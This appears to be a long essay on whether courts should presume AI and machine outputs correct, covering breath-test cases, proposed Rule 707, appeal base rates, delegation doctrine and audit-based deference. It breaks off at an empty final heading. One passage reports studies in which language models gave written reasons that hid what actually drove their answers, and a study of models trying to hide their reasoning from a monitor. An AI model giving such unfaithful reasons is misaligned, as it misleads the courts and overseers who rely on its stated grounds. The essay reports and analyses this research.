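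In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's supreme court faced the harder question of whether a machine's output is true. People accused of drink-driving had challenged a breath-test machine called the Alcotest 7110, and the court had experts examine the machine's source code, the instructions that programmers write. According to Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024), one expert documented 19,500 errors in the code and believed that nine of them could affect a reading. The court still allowed the readings as evidence, partly because he couldn't say with "reasonable certainty" that the errors had caused a false reading in the case at hand. It did require changes to the program for future use.

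Even the expert thought that only nine of the 19,500 errors could matter to a driver, so the total overstates the problem. But the court's test was demanding, because someone who reads the code may be able to say under what conditions it fails but can seldom show that it failed on a particular night. The disability claimant would have the same trouble showing that the model erred in her case if her only evidence was its overall error rate.

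Reading the code also can't reveal every fault. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the same court rejected readings from Alcotest machines that a police sergeant had calibrated without a required temperature check. More than 20,000 tests came from machines he had handled.

### Roth's case for a right to test

Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that trials give people too little opportunity to test evidence from machines. Cross-examining a programmer reveals much less than cross-examining an eyewitness, because the programmer didn't work out the result in the case and may not know how the software reached it. But the same software runs in case after case, so independent experts can measure its accuracy before any trial.

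Roth would make such testing compulsory for software that produces evidence in criminal cases. She would also let defendants run the program with different inputs, and give their experts the training and licences to use it. They could see its earlier outputs and training data and, where necessary, its source code. A company couldn't refuse a defendant this access by claiming a trade secret, though trusted outsiders could do the general testing confidentially.

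The right to change the inputs would be particularly useful to the woman. Her statistician could delete the gap in treatment from her file and run the model again. If it no longer recommended ending her benefit, he would know, without reading any code, that the recommendation had depended on the gap.

English law currently protects people against errors in the data given to a computer. As Roth points out, if a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, an English criminal court will admit it only with proof that the information was accurate. A prosecutor has to prove that the right data went in, but can presume that the program handled it properly. The rule fits the Law Commission's old belief that most errors come from the data, but it would have done little for Misra, whose complaint was about the program.

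Some outputs are hard to check even with full access. Software that analyses mixed DNA may report that the evidence is a million times more likely if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they didn't. Testers can count how often the software wrongly links people to samples, but they have no true value to compare with "a million". Roth wants experts to examine the code and the assumptions behind such numbers. That is expensive, and she accepts that access does little for a defendant who can't consult an expert. Her proposals therefore need public money, though the tests she wants before trial would also serve every later defendant.

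### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In American federal trials, a party may be able to avoid Rule 702's reliability test for expert witnesses by offering a machine's conclusion without an expert. For example, a police officer who ran a facial-recognition search could report the match without knowing how the system works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability test to the output whenever the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The side relying on the output would then have to prove that it is reliable, which is the opposite of presuming it correct.

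The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules released the proposal for public comment in August 2025. This version covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of simple scientific instruments, according to the committee's *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* (2026). The comment period ended in February 2026, after two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

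On 7 May the committee decided not to advance the rule. Furman (2026) summarises the objections in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Some critics feared the rule would encourage people to offer AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied that the existing rules already allow this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

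The committee rewrote the rule and kept it for further study. The new draft covers only AI and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The side offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced it, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, possibly including independent test results. The committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

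The new draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The disability model fits that definition, but an accounting program that adds up a day's sales probably doesn't. Rule 707 might therefore not apply if an American company used a system like Horizon to prosecute its branch managers.

### Why contested outputs are wrong more often

A system that is nearly always right can still be wrong in a large share of the cases people appeal. Its owner may nonetheless cite its overall accuracy to defend a presumption that its output is correct. Suppose an agency uses software to deny 100,000 claims, and 3% of the denials are wrong. If 40% of the 3,000 people wrongly denied appeal, they bring 1,200 appeals. If only 2% of the 97,000 people rightly denied appeal, because most of them know they don't qualify, they bring 1,940. The denial was wrong in 1,200 of the 3,140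 appeals, or 38%.

In general, if $e$ is the share of denials that are wrong, $a_w$ the share of wrongly denied people who appeal and $a_r$ the share of rightly denied people who appeal, then

$$\text{share of appeals that concern wrong denials} = \frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_r} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.40}{0.03 \times 0.40 + 0.97 \times 0.02} \approx 38\%$$

The software is right in 97% of all denials but only 62% of those that people contest, so a judge who presumes a contested denial is correct because of the 97% figure is using the wrong number. The 62% figure depends heavily on who appeals. If only 10% of the wrongly denied appealed, the software would be right in about 87% of contested denials. If the rightly and wrongly denied appealed at the same rate, it would be right in 97% of them.

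Because 62% is still more than half, a judge who knew nothing else about a case would be right more often by siding with the software than with the claimant. The calculation is therefore compatible with a weak presumption that disappears once the claimant produces some evidence. But it counts against a strong presumption, which would require a great deal of proof from people who are right 38% of the time.

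Appeals within the agency also change the share of wrong denials among the cases that reach court. Suppose these appeals correct 1,000 of the 1,200 wrong denials, leave all the right ones in place, and everyone who loses goes to court. The court would then hear 2,140 cases, of which 200, or about 9%, concern wrong denials. If the agency's appeal officers approve whatever the software decided, the share stays at 38%. To decide how far to trust a contested output, a court therefore needs to know how good the earlier appeals were, as well as how accurate the software is.

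In 2023, private Medicare insurers in the United States refused about 6% of requests to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients appealed against about 12% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80% of those. The reversal rate isn't an error rate for software, since people made many of the refusals and some patients sent in new documents. But the figures show that a low refusal rate is a poor guide to how contested cases turn out.

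A similar selection took place before the Horizon trials, because the Post Office prosecuted only when the software showed a shortfall. If software produced a million monthly branch accounts, with false shortfalls in 100 of them and shortfalls from real thefts in another 200, then 99.99% of the accounts would be correct, but a third of the shortfalls would be false.

No rule about evidence helps people who never appeal. In the first example, 1,800 wrongly denied people do not appeal, and a strong presumption would probably discourage others from appealing. The agency could find these people only by rechecking a sample of all its denials.

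### How much proof for which record

There is a good argument for some presumption. Almost every trial now involves phone records, emails or bank statements. If the side relying on them had to prove each time that the computers worked, a defendant could delay a hopeless case by disputing every timestamp, and victims would wait longer for a verdict. Lady Kidron, who criticises the English presumption, accepts that the number of computers makes reform difficult. American rule-makers have a similar concern. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) deals with showing that a process produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, quotes a committee memo's warning that abolishing the rule could cause problems for "simple machine-generated evidence".

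Several reformers would therefore vary the requirement with the technology. According to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), the Ministry of Justice wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not data that a device merely records. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, would require more scrutiny of complex or opaque technology and put the burden on the prosecution. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby goes further in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, proposing to reverse the presumption and accredit developers, certifiers, police and expert witnesses. He expects insurers to help close the gap between the reliability courts want and what manufacturers provide, though insurers would find it hard to price the risk of undiscovered bugs.

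| Rule | Who has to show something first | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69, England, until 2000 | The side using the computer document | That the computer worked properly, often by certificate |
| English presumption, since 2000 | The side disputing it | Some evidence of a fault |
| Robodebt, in practice | The welfare recipient | Actual earnings in each fortnight |
| California, section 1552 | The side disputing the printout | Some evidence that it is inaccurate or unreliable |
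| Rule 707, 2026 draft | The side using the AI output | That it is reliable, ordinarily through an expert |
| PROBabLE Futures proposal | The prosecution | More for complex or opaque technology |

The ministry's distinction between recorded and generated evidence is hard to apply. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash should be in the till. If it lost or duplicated a transaction, the fault could have been in the recording or the calculation. It may be more useful to ask whether the person disputing a result can check it without the software. Someone who disputes a phone company's record of a call can compare it with the records of the other person's phone company. A subpostmaster usually had no separate set of accounts to compare with Horizon.

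On that approach, a court could presume that the welfare agency's computer correctly recorded when a medical report arrived, because the doctor's office should have a record of sending it. The court would not presume that the model's recommendation was correct, because nobody outside the agency can reproduce it. The agency would have to give the model's error rate for people with conditions like the woman's, preferably from independent tests, and let her expert try different inputs. An audit might eventually spare the agency from having to prove some of these things in every case.

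Changing the rules of evidence for trials, even by adopting Rule 707, wouldn't get her this. Social Security hearings don't have to follow those rules, and a court reviewing the decision later doesn't normally take new evidence. Congress or the agency would have to write the requirement into the agency's own procedures, so that it applied while she could still add to the record.

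## Whether the reasons for deferring to agencies apply to AI systems

A court could defer to the disability model's output without presuming it correct. American courts have had several reasons for deferring to agencies. Congress chose the agency to decide, the agency knows its field, and its leaders answer to an elected president. It also has to follow a fair procedure, explain itself and treat similar cases alike. Good test results can supply only some of these reasons, since even a model that is right more often than every caseworker in the office has no mandate from Congress.

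### Delegation

Congress gave the Social Security Administration the power to decide claims for federal disability benefits. If the agency approves whatever a model it bought recommends, it may have handed part of that power to the company that built the model. The leading American case on this kind of transfer concerns telephone regulation.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) make established local phone companies share parts of their networks with new rivals. The FCC had to consider whether the rivals would be impaired without access. It found that they needed the switches serving homes and small businesses, but that local conditions varied too much for one national answer. So it let state regulators decide where to make exceptions and gave them almost unlimited discretion to define a local market. Anyone unhappy with a state's decision could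 ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC didn't promise to answer.

In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an agency may pass decisions to its own subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise, but may pass them to outsiders, public or private, only if Congress affirmatively allowed it. When an outsider decides, people can't easily tell whom to hold responsible, and the outsider may pursue its own aims. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, recalls that the earlier cases looked like a "confusing mess" to him when he was a law clerk.

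The ruling allows agencies to use outside help. An agency can make a permit depend on someone else's relevant decision, as a national seashore did when it required drivers to hold a permit from a neighbouring town. It can also ask for advice or pay a contractor to survey treatment centres. But it must make the final decision itself and may not "rubber-stamp" an outsider's decision.

A caseworker who approves recommendations in two minutes each appears to be rubber-stamping them. The agency would answer that the case doesn't apply, because the FCC gave power to state officials, whereas a model is only a tool, like a calculator. But the maker of a model, unlike the maker of a calculator, chooses how many disabled people may wrongly lose their income.

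So it helps to ask who made the choices inside the model. Let $p$ be the model's estimate of the chance that a person can work, and suppose that wrongly ending a benefit is $r$ times as bad as wrongly continuing one. Ending the benefit does less expected harm when

$$(1-p)\,r < p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{r}{1+r}$$

A threshold of 70% therefore treats a wrongful termination as about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful continuation, and a threshold of 90% treats it as nine times as bad. If officials debated the ratio and set the threshold to match, the model applies their policy. If the vendor delivered the software set to 70% and nobody at the agency asked why, the vendor made a policy choice that Congress had left to the agency.

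The agency may not be able to find out what choices the vendor made in building a tool. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026), commercial licences often prevent the government from seeing the architecture and training data of the tools it uses. An agency may also get tools from elsewhere in government. Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* describes a presentation to the US housing department about SweetREX, an AI tool created by a third-year economics student. At the time, the administration was aiming to eliminate half of all federal rules. A department that used such a tool would have to show that it had judged each rule by the housing statutes rather than by that target.

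Besides the limits in statutes, the Constitution restricts what Congress can delegate. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, make a strong case that algorithms are within those limits. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives its power, and courts have accepted principles as loose as acting in the public interest. Machine learning requires an *objective function*, a goal stated in precise mathematical terms. They argue that if such loose principles meet the constitutional requirement, an objective function must meet it too.

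They also distinguish algorithms from private businesses. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court rejected a law that based wages and hours throughout the coal industry on agreements between the largest producers and the miners. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* explains that the Court objected to businesses regulating their own competitors. Software has no competitors and no self-interest. It optimises the goals that people specify, and officials keep control of those goals and of how the results are used.

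Coglianese and Lehr are right about software, but their argument assumes that officials specify the software's goal. A vendor has its own interests and may choose a goal because it is easy to measure or makes the product look good. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, doubt that a number for software to maximise resembles a principle that guides officials. They add that Coglianese and Lehr apply the test for a lawful delegation without asking why the law allows delegation. The law lets Congress give power to agencies because agencies can build up expertise and adapt to circumstances. An agency that passes its decisions to a system it doesn't understand gives up the qualities that justified its power.

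Danielle Citron argued in her 2008 article *Technological Due Process* that agencies were in effect delegating rule-making to programmers. Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public comment. It required staff to ask applicants whether they were beggars, and it denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to state law. Citron thought that policy changes made in code deserve no deference, though courts would seldom get to review them.

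The Supreme Court has been fairly permissive about agencies using private help. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a subsidy fund for which a private administrator projects costs and the FCC uses those projections to set a levy on phone companies. Legis1 reads the ruling as requiring only that an agency keep final approval. That reading is probably too loose, because the Court also relied on the FCC's control over the administrator. An agency that can't see a model's training data, and can't change its threshold without the vendor's consent, has much less control.

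### Expertise and measured accuracy

Courts usually assume that an agency has expertise, but an agency can be expert in disability without being expert in its software. Arkansas's home-care algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Calo and Citron report that state officials admitted they didn't know how the system worked. In court, the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed errors and in many instances lacked the expertise to detect them. A judge therefore had no basis for deferring to the agency's expertise on that algorithm.

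Neither a vendor's reputation nor a high score on a general medical exam shows that a model can judge whether a particular claimant can hold down a job. The agency could test this by measuring how often the model is right on the agency's own files. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, would ask whether an automated tool does better than the existing process. That comparison is fair because human officials make many mistakes and courts rarely require an agency to count them. Coglianese and Lehr, in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, expect sensible uses of machine learning to be more accurate, less biased and more efficient. If tests of the disability model confirm this, the agency would have better evidence of its competence than most agencies give a court.

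The tests need reliable answers to compare the model's outputs with. Developers often use past decisions, which measures how often the model agrees with the officials who made them. Suppose those officials were right 90% of the time and the model matches 95% of their decisions. The model's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of the decisions it departs from were right.

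A model's accuracy can also decline when circumstances change. During a pandemic, many patients miss appointments because clinics are closed. An experienced official would realise that a gap in treatment is no longer a reliable sign of recovery, but a model trained on earlier files would keep counting it as one until someone retrained or corrected it. Calo and Citron have this kind of flexibility in mind when they say that automation discards the qualities that justify having agencies.

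A reviewer may be less accurate than the system, as in the earlier example, where the caseworkers' review raised the error rate from 5% to 5.85%. A court would then have no good reason to give a result extra weight just because an experienced official agreed with it. The agency could limit caseworkers to checking for errors they have been shown to catch, such as a missing medical report, and leave the rest to the model. But it would then need legal authority to treat the model's output as its decision, and test results don't provide that authority.

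Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four grounds for a right to have a human decide: overall accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to make reasoned and individual decisions, and harmful effects on society. He concludes that none of them justifies the right in general. Huq argues that machine learning suits high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, which include welfare decisions but exclude many matters that now go to trial. For those high-volume decisions, he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarizes his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

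A model is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of being able to work, about 70% can. If 60% of all claimants can work, a model that gives every claimant a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which of them can work. Huq's right also has to address discrimination, privacy and due process, so a judge would need to look at much more than calibration. His proposal is favorable to machine decisions but gives courts no reason to accept them without examination.

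*AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) makes the best philosophical argument for relying on a system that nobody can fully explain. People already depend on doctors, engineers and weather forecasters whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient can reasonably and ethically act on a diagnosis even though she would need something like medical training to understand it completely. Ross thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, so they may be entitled to use an opaque system if they can establish trust in another way. She cites Principle 8 of the Asilomar principles as part of the general push for transparency that she wants to re-examine.

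Her argument works well for a forecast that anyone can compare with the next day's weather. It works less well for the disability model, because the agency seldom learns whether someone whose benefit it stopped could really work. The woman in the disability case also can't choose the model, ask it questions or get a second opinion, as a patient can with a doctor. And unlike a patient who trusts a doctor with her own health, a judge who trusts the model risks someone else's income. Ross accepts that opaque systems need particular care where they could seriously harm people, and she counts unfair treatment as a harm.

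### Accountability to elected officials

Political accountability was a reason to defer to agencies on policy. It gives little reason to defer to findings about individuals, whether a person or a model makes them, because voters can't and shouldn't settle questions such as whether a particular woman's back has healed. Political accountability is more relevant to the 70% threshold.

When the Supreme Court heard the cases that ended *Chevron*, Justice Kagan used AI as an example. She presumed that Congress would want questions about AI to go to people who know the subject and are "accountable to the political process" (quoted in Richardson 2024, *Chevron Deference and Artificial Intelligence*). But she was defending deference to the officials who regulate AI, who can lose their jobs over a bad rule and be summoned by Congress to explain it. Her argument doesn't extend to the AI systems that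 officials use, because those systems can't be held accountable in these ways.

Officials remain accountable for using the software. Judge McMahon's decision on the humanities grants makes it hard for an agency to blame the software. This helps as long as the agency can change the software when the public objects.

Public pressure doesn't always improve decisions. Huq mentions that Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city went back to relying on human judgment and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents may have had a good reason, such as wanting the city to check every street. But if a court had deferred to the city because the city had listened to its residents, the court would have deferred to the less accurate method.

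Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that accuracy can't replace accountability. He says that, except in extreme cases, a good aim isn't enough to justify power over other people. Those who hold power must also keep to known limits and procedures, and they need authorisation, typically through democratic processes. Using power competently doesn't give anyone a right to it. His example is COMPAS, the program that scores defendants. Its maker's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another, though no voter there authorised that choice.

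Lazar derives a *publicity requirement* from this. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether those in power are using their power legitimately, which they can't do if the tools behind the decisions are secret or incomprehensible. He doesn't seem to mean specialists, so a technical report that only statisticians can follow might not be enough. The duty is to the whole political community, so a private explanation to the woman wouldn't satisfy it either.

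A defender of the model could reply that caseworkers are opaque too. The public can't inspect a caseworker's mind, and a published model with published test results may reveal more about how the agency treats people than a thousand separate human judgments. That is a good reply if the agency does publish them, but not if a vendor claims the weights as a trade secret. Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, accept that a rational answer is enough for many questions. For others, how and why someone reached the answer, and who can be held to account, may matter more than the answer. Whether to stop a disabled person's income seems to be a question of the second kind.

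### Fair procedure and true reasons

Administrative law may also have lessons for people who want to hand decisions to AI, because courts and legislatures oversee agencies that know more than they do (Caputo, 2025, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*). A judge who can't tell whether an agency's answer is right can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a plausible justification thought up later. Caputo would require the same of AI systems that help govern AI. He would also limit each delegation to a specific purpose, let the public take part, and leave some matters, such as military uses of autonomous AI, to people or to AI under close human supervision.

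Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and it concerns the governance of AI, not benefits. But he suggests that examining a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning might give people a better guarantee of legitimacy than human agencies provide. If he is right, that would strengthen the case for deference in general.

That depends on whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in 2025. They gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. In the remaining cases, the written reasoning gave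 other grounds for the answer.

Another Anthropic team examined the internal workings of a smaller model while it added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum, and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

More encouragingly, a team at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task is too difficult to do without written steps, models have trouble hiding what they are doing from a monitor that reads those steps. The models in these studies are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. An agency that wants a court to credit a model's stated reasons should still test that model on the task in question, because a model can write fluent reasoning whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

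Suppose a language model wrote that the woman could work because her latest scan showed improvement, but the gap in her treatment had actually produced the recommendation. A court reviewing the written grounds, as *Chenery* requires, would be reviewing false ones. Human officials also rationalise, but a model is easier to check because an expert can rerun it with the gap removed from her record.

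Such tests can help an agency determine which factors a model considers and how heavily it weighs them, so the claim in *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* that an agency cannot do so is too strong. However, changing one fact at a time may miss effects that appear only when several facts occur together.

An accurate explanation of how a system reached a decision may still fail to justify it. Some American health systems used an algorithm that predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated the figure as a measure of medical need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them. Researchers could see exactly how the algorithm worked, but a description of the calculation alone wouldn't have revealed that mistake.

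Bell (2021) points to a related problem, the nonintuitive correlations that machine learning finds. Administrative law expects agencies to judge people individually by criteria announced in advance. Suppose people who phone the agency before 9 a.m. are more often able to work. A model could use this to become more accurate, but the time of a phone call isn't medical improvement, so a decision based on it could fail the *State Farm* test.

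A person can make a model's draft reasons her own by checking them against the evidence and agreeing with them. Nevada planned something like this for unemployment claims, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). A tool would read the hearing transcript and documents and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. The state aimed to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Few people can read a hearing transcript in five minutes, let alone compare it with a draft. If the referee disagreed with the tool, the department would investigate. This could help find faults in the software, but it would also give a busy referee a reason to sign the draft rather than revise it.

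Courts even defer to agencies on whether their procedures are fair. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a man had lost his disability benefit without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court gave "substantial weight" to the programme administrators' good-faith judgment that their procedures were adequate. It also noted that he could see the agency's evidence and respond in writing before the benefit stopped. An agency that adds a secret model to the process can't rely on that reasoning unless it reconsiders whether claimants can still answer the case against them.

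### Consistency and repeated errors

Software has an advantage in treating like cases alike, which the Texas bail magistrates often failed to do. A conventional predictive model gives identical files the same score unless someone updates it in between. Language models are less consistent, because they can give different answers for the same file on different runs.

The same property spreads mistakes. Suppose 20 caseworkers split 10,000 files evenly, and each has 20 files from people who stopped treatment because doctors could do nothing more for them. A caseworker who reads the gap in treatment as a sign of recovery gets her 20 cases wrong. A model that handles all the files and makes the same mistake gets all 400 wrong. On appeal, another caseworker would probably correct her error, but running the model again would repeat its error.

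In Michigan, a crude data-matching program wrongly ended food assistance for more than 20,000 people. Errors can also spread from one state to another when both use the same product. Calo and Citron wrote in 2021 that New York was still using the algorithm that had failed in Arkansas. They conclude that automation has replaced the possibility of human bias with the guarantee of systemic bias. "Guarantee" is too strong, because a well-tested model may be less biased than the staff it replaces, but whatever bias it has will affect everyone in the same position.

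A repeated error is easier to correct than scattered ones. Once somebody discovers that the model misreads gaps in treatment, the agency can find and reopen all 400 files, whereas the single caseworker's 20 mistakes might never be discovered. Consistency should therefore count in the agency's favour only if the agency has a duty to look for similar cases whenever one claimant proves an error. Without that duty, the other 399 claimants would still lose their benefits because of the same error.

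Consistency with the past can also preserve old mistakes. Chesterman and colleagues report that software in China gives judges an "abnormal judgment warning" when a proposed outcome departs significantly from past data. The warning may catch a careless ruling, but it may also discourage a judge who has noticed that the earlier rulings were wrong.

### What the model could earn under *Skidmore*

Of the American rules on deference, *Skidmore* suits an AI output best, because it has the court give weight to a decision according to the quality of the work behind it and leaves the judge free to disagree. But *Skidmore* concerns an agency's reading of a statute, and the disability model mostly makes predictions about people, so a court would be using the factors for a different purpose.

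| *Skidmore* factor | What could count in the model's favour | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough consideration | Independent tests on many files, reported by medical condition | It may lack the woman's latest medical report, and the caseworker gave her file two minutes |
| Sound reasoning | Tests that show which facts change the result | It treats a gap in treatment as recovery |
| Consistency over time | Identical files get identical scores | Nobody reconsiders the question each time the model runs |
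| Specialised experience | Its training data contain more files than any judge will see | Those files may contain old mistakes |

Consistency is the factor a model could satisfy most easily, but it should count the least in the model's favor. When an agency has read a statute the same way for thirty years, successive officials have had the chance to reject that reading and haven't. A model that gives the same answer 10,000 times has applied the same set of weights each time, so the repetition adds almost no support for the first answer.

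Experience supports some deference if the agency can show that most of the old decisions in the training data were right. The agency could meet the thoroughness factor by paying for proper tests and making sure that the model and the caseworker both had the complete file. Sound reasoning is the hardest of the four factors to meet. Input tests can show that a recommendation depends on the right facts, but someone who understands the medicine still has to explain why those facts mean that a person can work.

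In the woman's case, a judge would have good grounds to give the recommendation almost no weight, because it rests on a gap in treatment that may mean only that her doctors had nothing left to try. The same model's recommendation would deserve more weight for a claimant with a complete file, steady treatment and a condition for which the model has tested well. To show the judge how reliable the model is for each claimant, the agency would need error rates for each kind of case, not just an average.

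## Deference that an agency earns by having its AI audited

An agency has little reason to publish error rates for each kind of case if courts will defer to it without them. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes "deference to audit", under which a court would presume that the technical parts of an agency's decision are reasonable if the agency documents and tests its AI system and has someone independent verify the results. An agency that skipped this work would face a more sceptical judge.

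Since the first federal railway commission, in 1887, courts have mostly overseen expert agencies by checking their procedure, such as whether they kept a record and gave reasons. Caputo doubts that requiring reasons will work as well for AI, because an agency can give a plausible explanation for an output without knowing what produced it. He would have technical experts test the system and judges check that the testing met a set standard. The rule would apply well beyond disability benefits, since federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

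### The dossier

An agency would compile a "Model and System Dossier" whenever it adopted an AI system to rely on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, so a court could read it and a challenger could contest it. Caputo suggests nine elements for the dossier, applied here to the disability model.

| Element | What the agency would record |
|---|---|
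| Identity and role | Whether the model only advises, whether a caseworker reads every recommendation, and how often caseworkers depart from it |
| Data | Which past cases trained the model, and the known gaps in them |
| Performance | Error rates, overall and for different groups and kinds of case |
| Stress tests | How the model handles odd files and attempts to fool it, and which weaknesses remain |
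| Monitoring | How the agency will notice falling accuracy, and when it will step in |
| Explanations | What anyone can reconstruct about a single recommendation, and how far to trust it |
| Change log | Every retraining or update, with the reason for it |
| Governance | The officials who own the system and can change it |
| Vendor limits | The agency's audit rights, and anything the vendor keeps secret |

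Much of this builds on OMB's guidance. Claimants ordinarily can't enforce that guidance in court, but they could use the dossier there. Calo and Citron point out that earlier benefits systems kept no audit trail showing the reasons for decisions, which made the decisions hard to challenge. A dossier would at least let the woman's lawyer see what the agency had tested, though it wouldn't make the disability model easy to understand.

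The paperwork would depend on the stakes, so a program that sorts incoming mail would need very little. AUSPUBLAW takes a similar view of explanations. A driver caught by a red-light camera doesn't need a full explanation of the ticket, and someone who applies online for a fishing licence doesn't need one if a human will hear an appeal reasonably soon. The stakes are much higher when an agency stops a disabled person's income.

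### When an update changes the rule

After an agency retrains a model, the model may treat an identical file differently even though the agency has not amended the regulation. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* calls this "invisible policymaking", in which design choices determine outcomes across many cases without public notice or comment.

Caputo would require new procedure after a *material* change, and gives four signs of one. The update may substantially alter how often the system approves claims. It may change which facts drive the outputs, for instance from work history to medical evidence. It may make the system less accurate for one group even though average accuracy improves. Or the agency may replace the model with one of a different type. After such a change, the agency would update the dossier, notify the public and explain the effect it expects.

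This is less work than notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and answers the important ones. But Caputo also argues that an update which materially alters the standard being applied amends the rule "in fact", so the ordinary amendment process should apply. Rulemaking can take years, so an agency would very much want to know which procedure it faced, and his four signs don't clearly separate the two.

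An agency could also avoid the trigger by splitting a large change into small updates. If it sets the threshold at a change of two percentage points in the share of claimants whose benefits the model would end, five updates of one point each would move that share by five points without reaching the threshold. Comparing each update with the last audited version would prevent this.

The trigger doesn't apply when circumstances change around an unchanged model, as when long COVID began to appear in disability claims. The agency would have to detect such changes through its monitoring plan.

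### What the presumption covers

A judge who applied deference to audit would ask whether the agency had complied with a defined audit regime, not whether the model's answer was right. The regime would require a dossier, performance and stress tests, monitoring, a change log and independent verification. If the agency had complied, the judge would presume that the "technical components" of its action were reasonable.

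Under Caputo's proposal, a presumption has to follow from test results, and it concerns the agency's care in choosing and checking a system. This is far weaker than presuming that an output is correct. The Center for Progressive Reform reports that officials treated recommendations from SweetREX, the tool for cutting federal rules, as presumptively correct and required staff who disagreed to justify themselves in writing.

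A challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests missed, a known weakness that it failed to fix, or monitoring too limited to detect a decline in performance. General distrust of AI wouldn't be enough. Value choices seem to fall outside the presumption, because Caputo wants the agency to explain in the record how it chose settings such as tolerable error rates. The woman could therefore challenge the 70% threshold as a policy choice even if every test of the model was sound.

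If a challenger proved a flaw, the court could cancel the affected decisions, or send the matter back to the agency and leave the decisions in force meanwhile. Caputo leans towards the second option when a system has decided masses of claims, since cancelling everything could disrupt millions of people the flaw didn't affect. He accepts that cancellation may be necessary if the system systematically turned away people who qualified. A court could also forbid one particular use of the system, or let the challenger's experts examine a vendor's secrets under a confidentiality order. For agency-wide failures, it could order outside audits or changes to how the agency buys AI.

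### Who would do the auditing

Judges can confirm that an audit took place, but someone else has to check whether its results are true. Caputo would combine three kinds of auditor. Units inside each agency would set the requirements for its records and check the records, although he concedes that these units may lack independence and share their colleagues' blind spots. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, and the agencies' inspectors general would check from outside. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, could specify which tests each system needs.

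A central office would then closely review high-impact systems, which make up about one in eight of the reported uses. Caputo compares this to the review of significant regulations by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. He suggests giving the job to that office or to a new unit in OMB, but leaves the location open.

All these bodies would need many more technical staff, as Caputo says. He doesn't specify whose verification is enough to earn the presumption. If an agency's own unit could supply the verification, the agency could earn the presumption with little effort, and a judge would learn little from it. The verification should therefore have to come from outside the agency.

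### How Caputo expects it to go wrong

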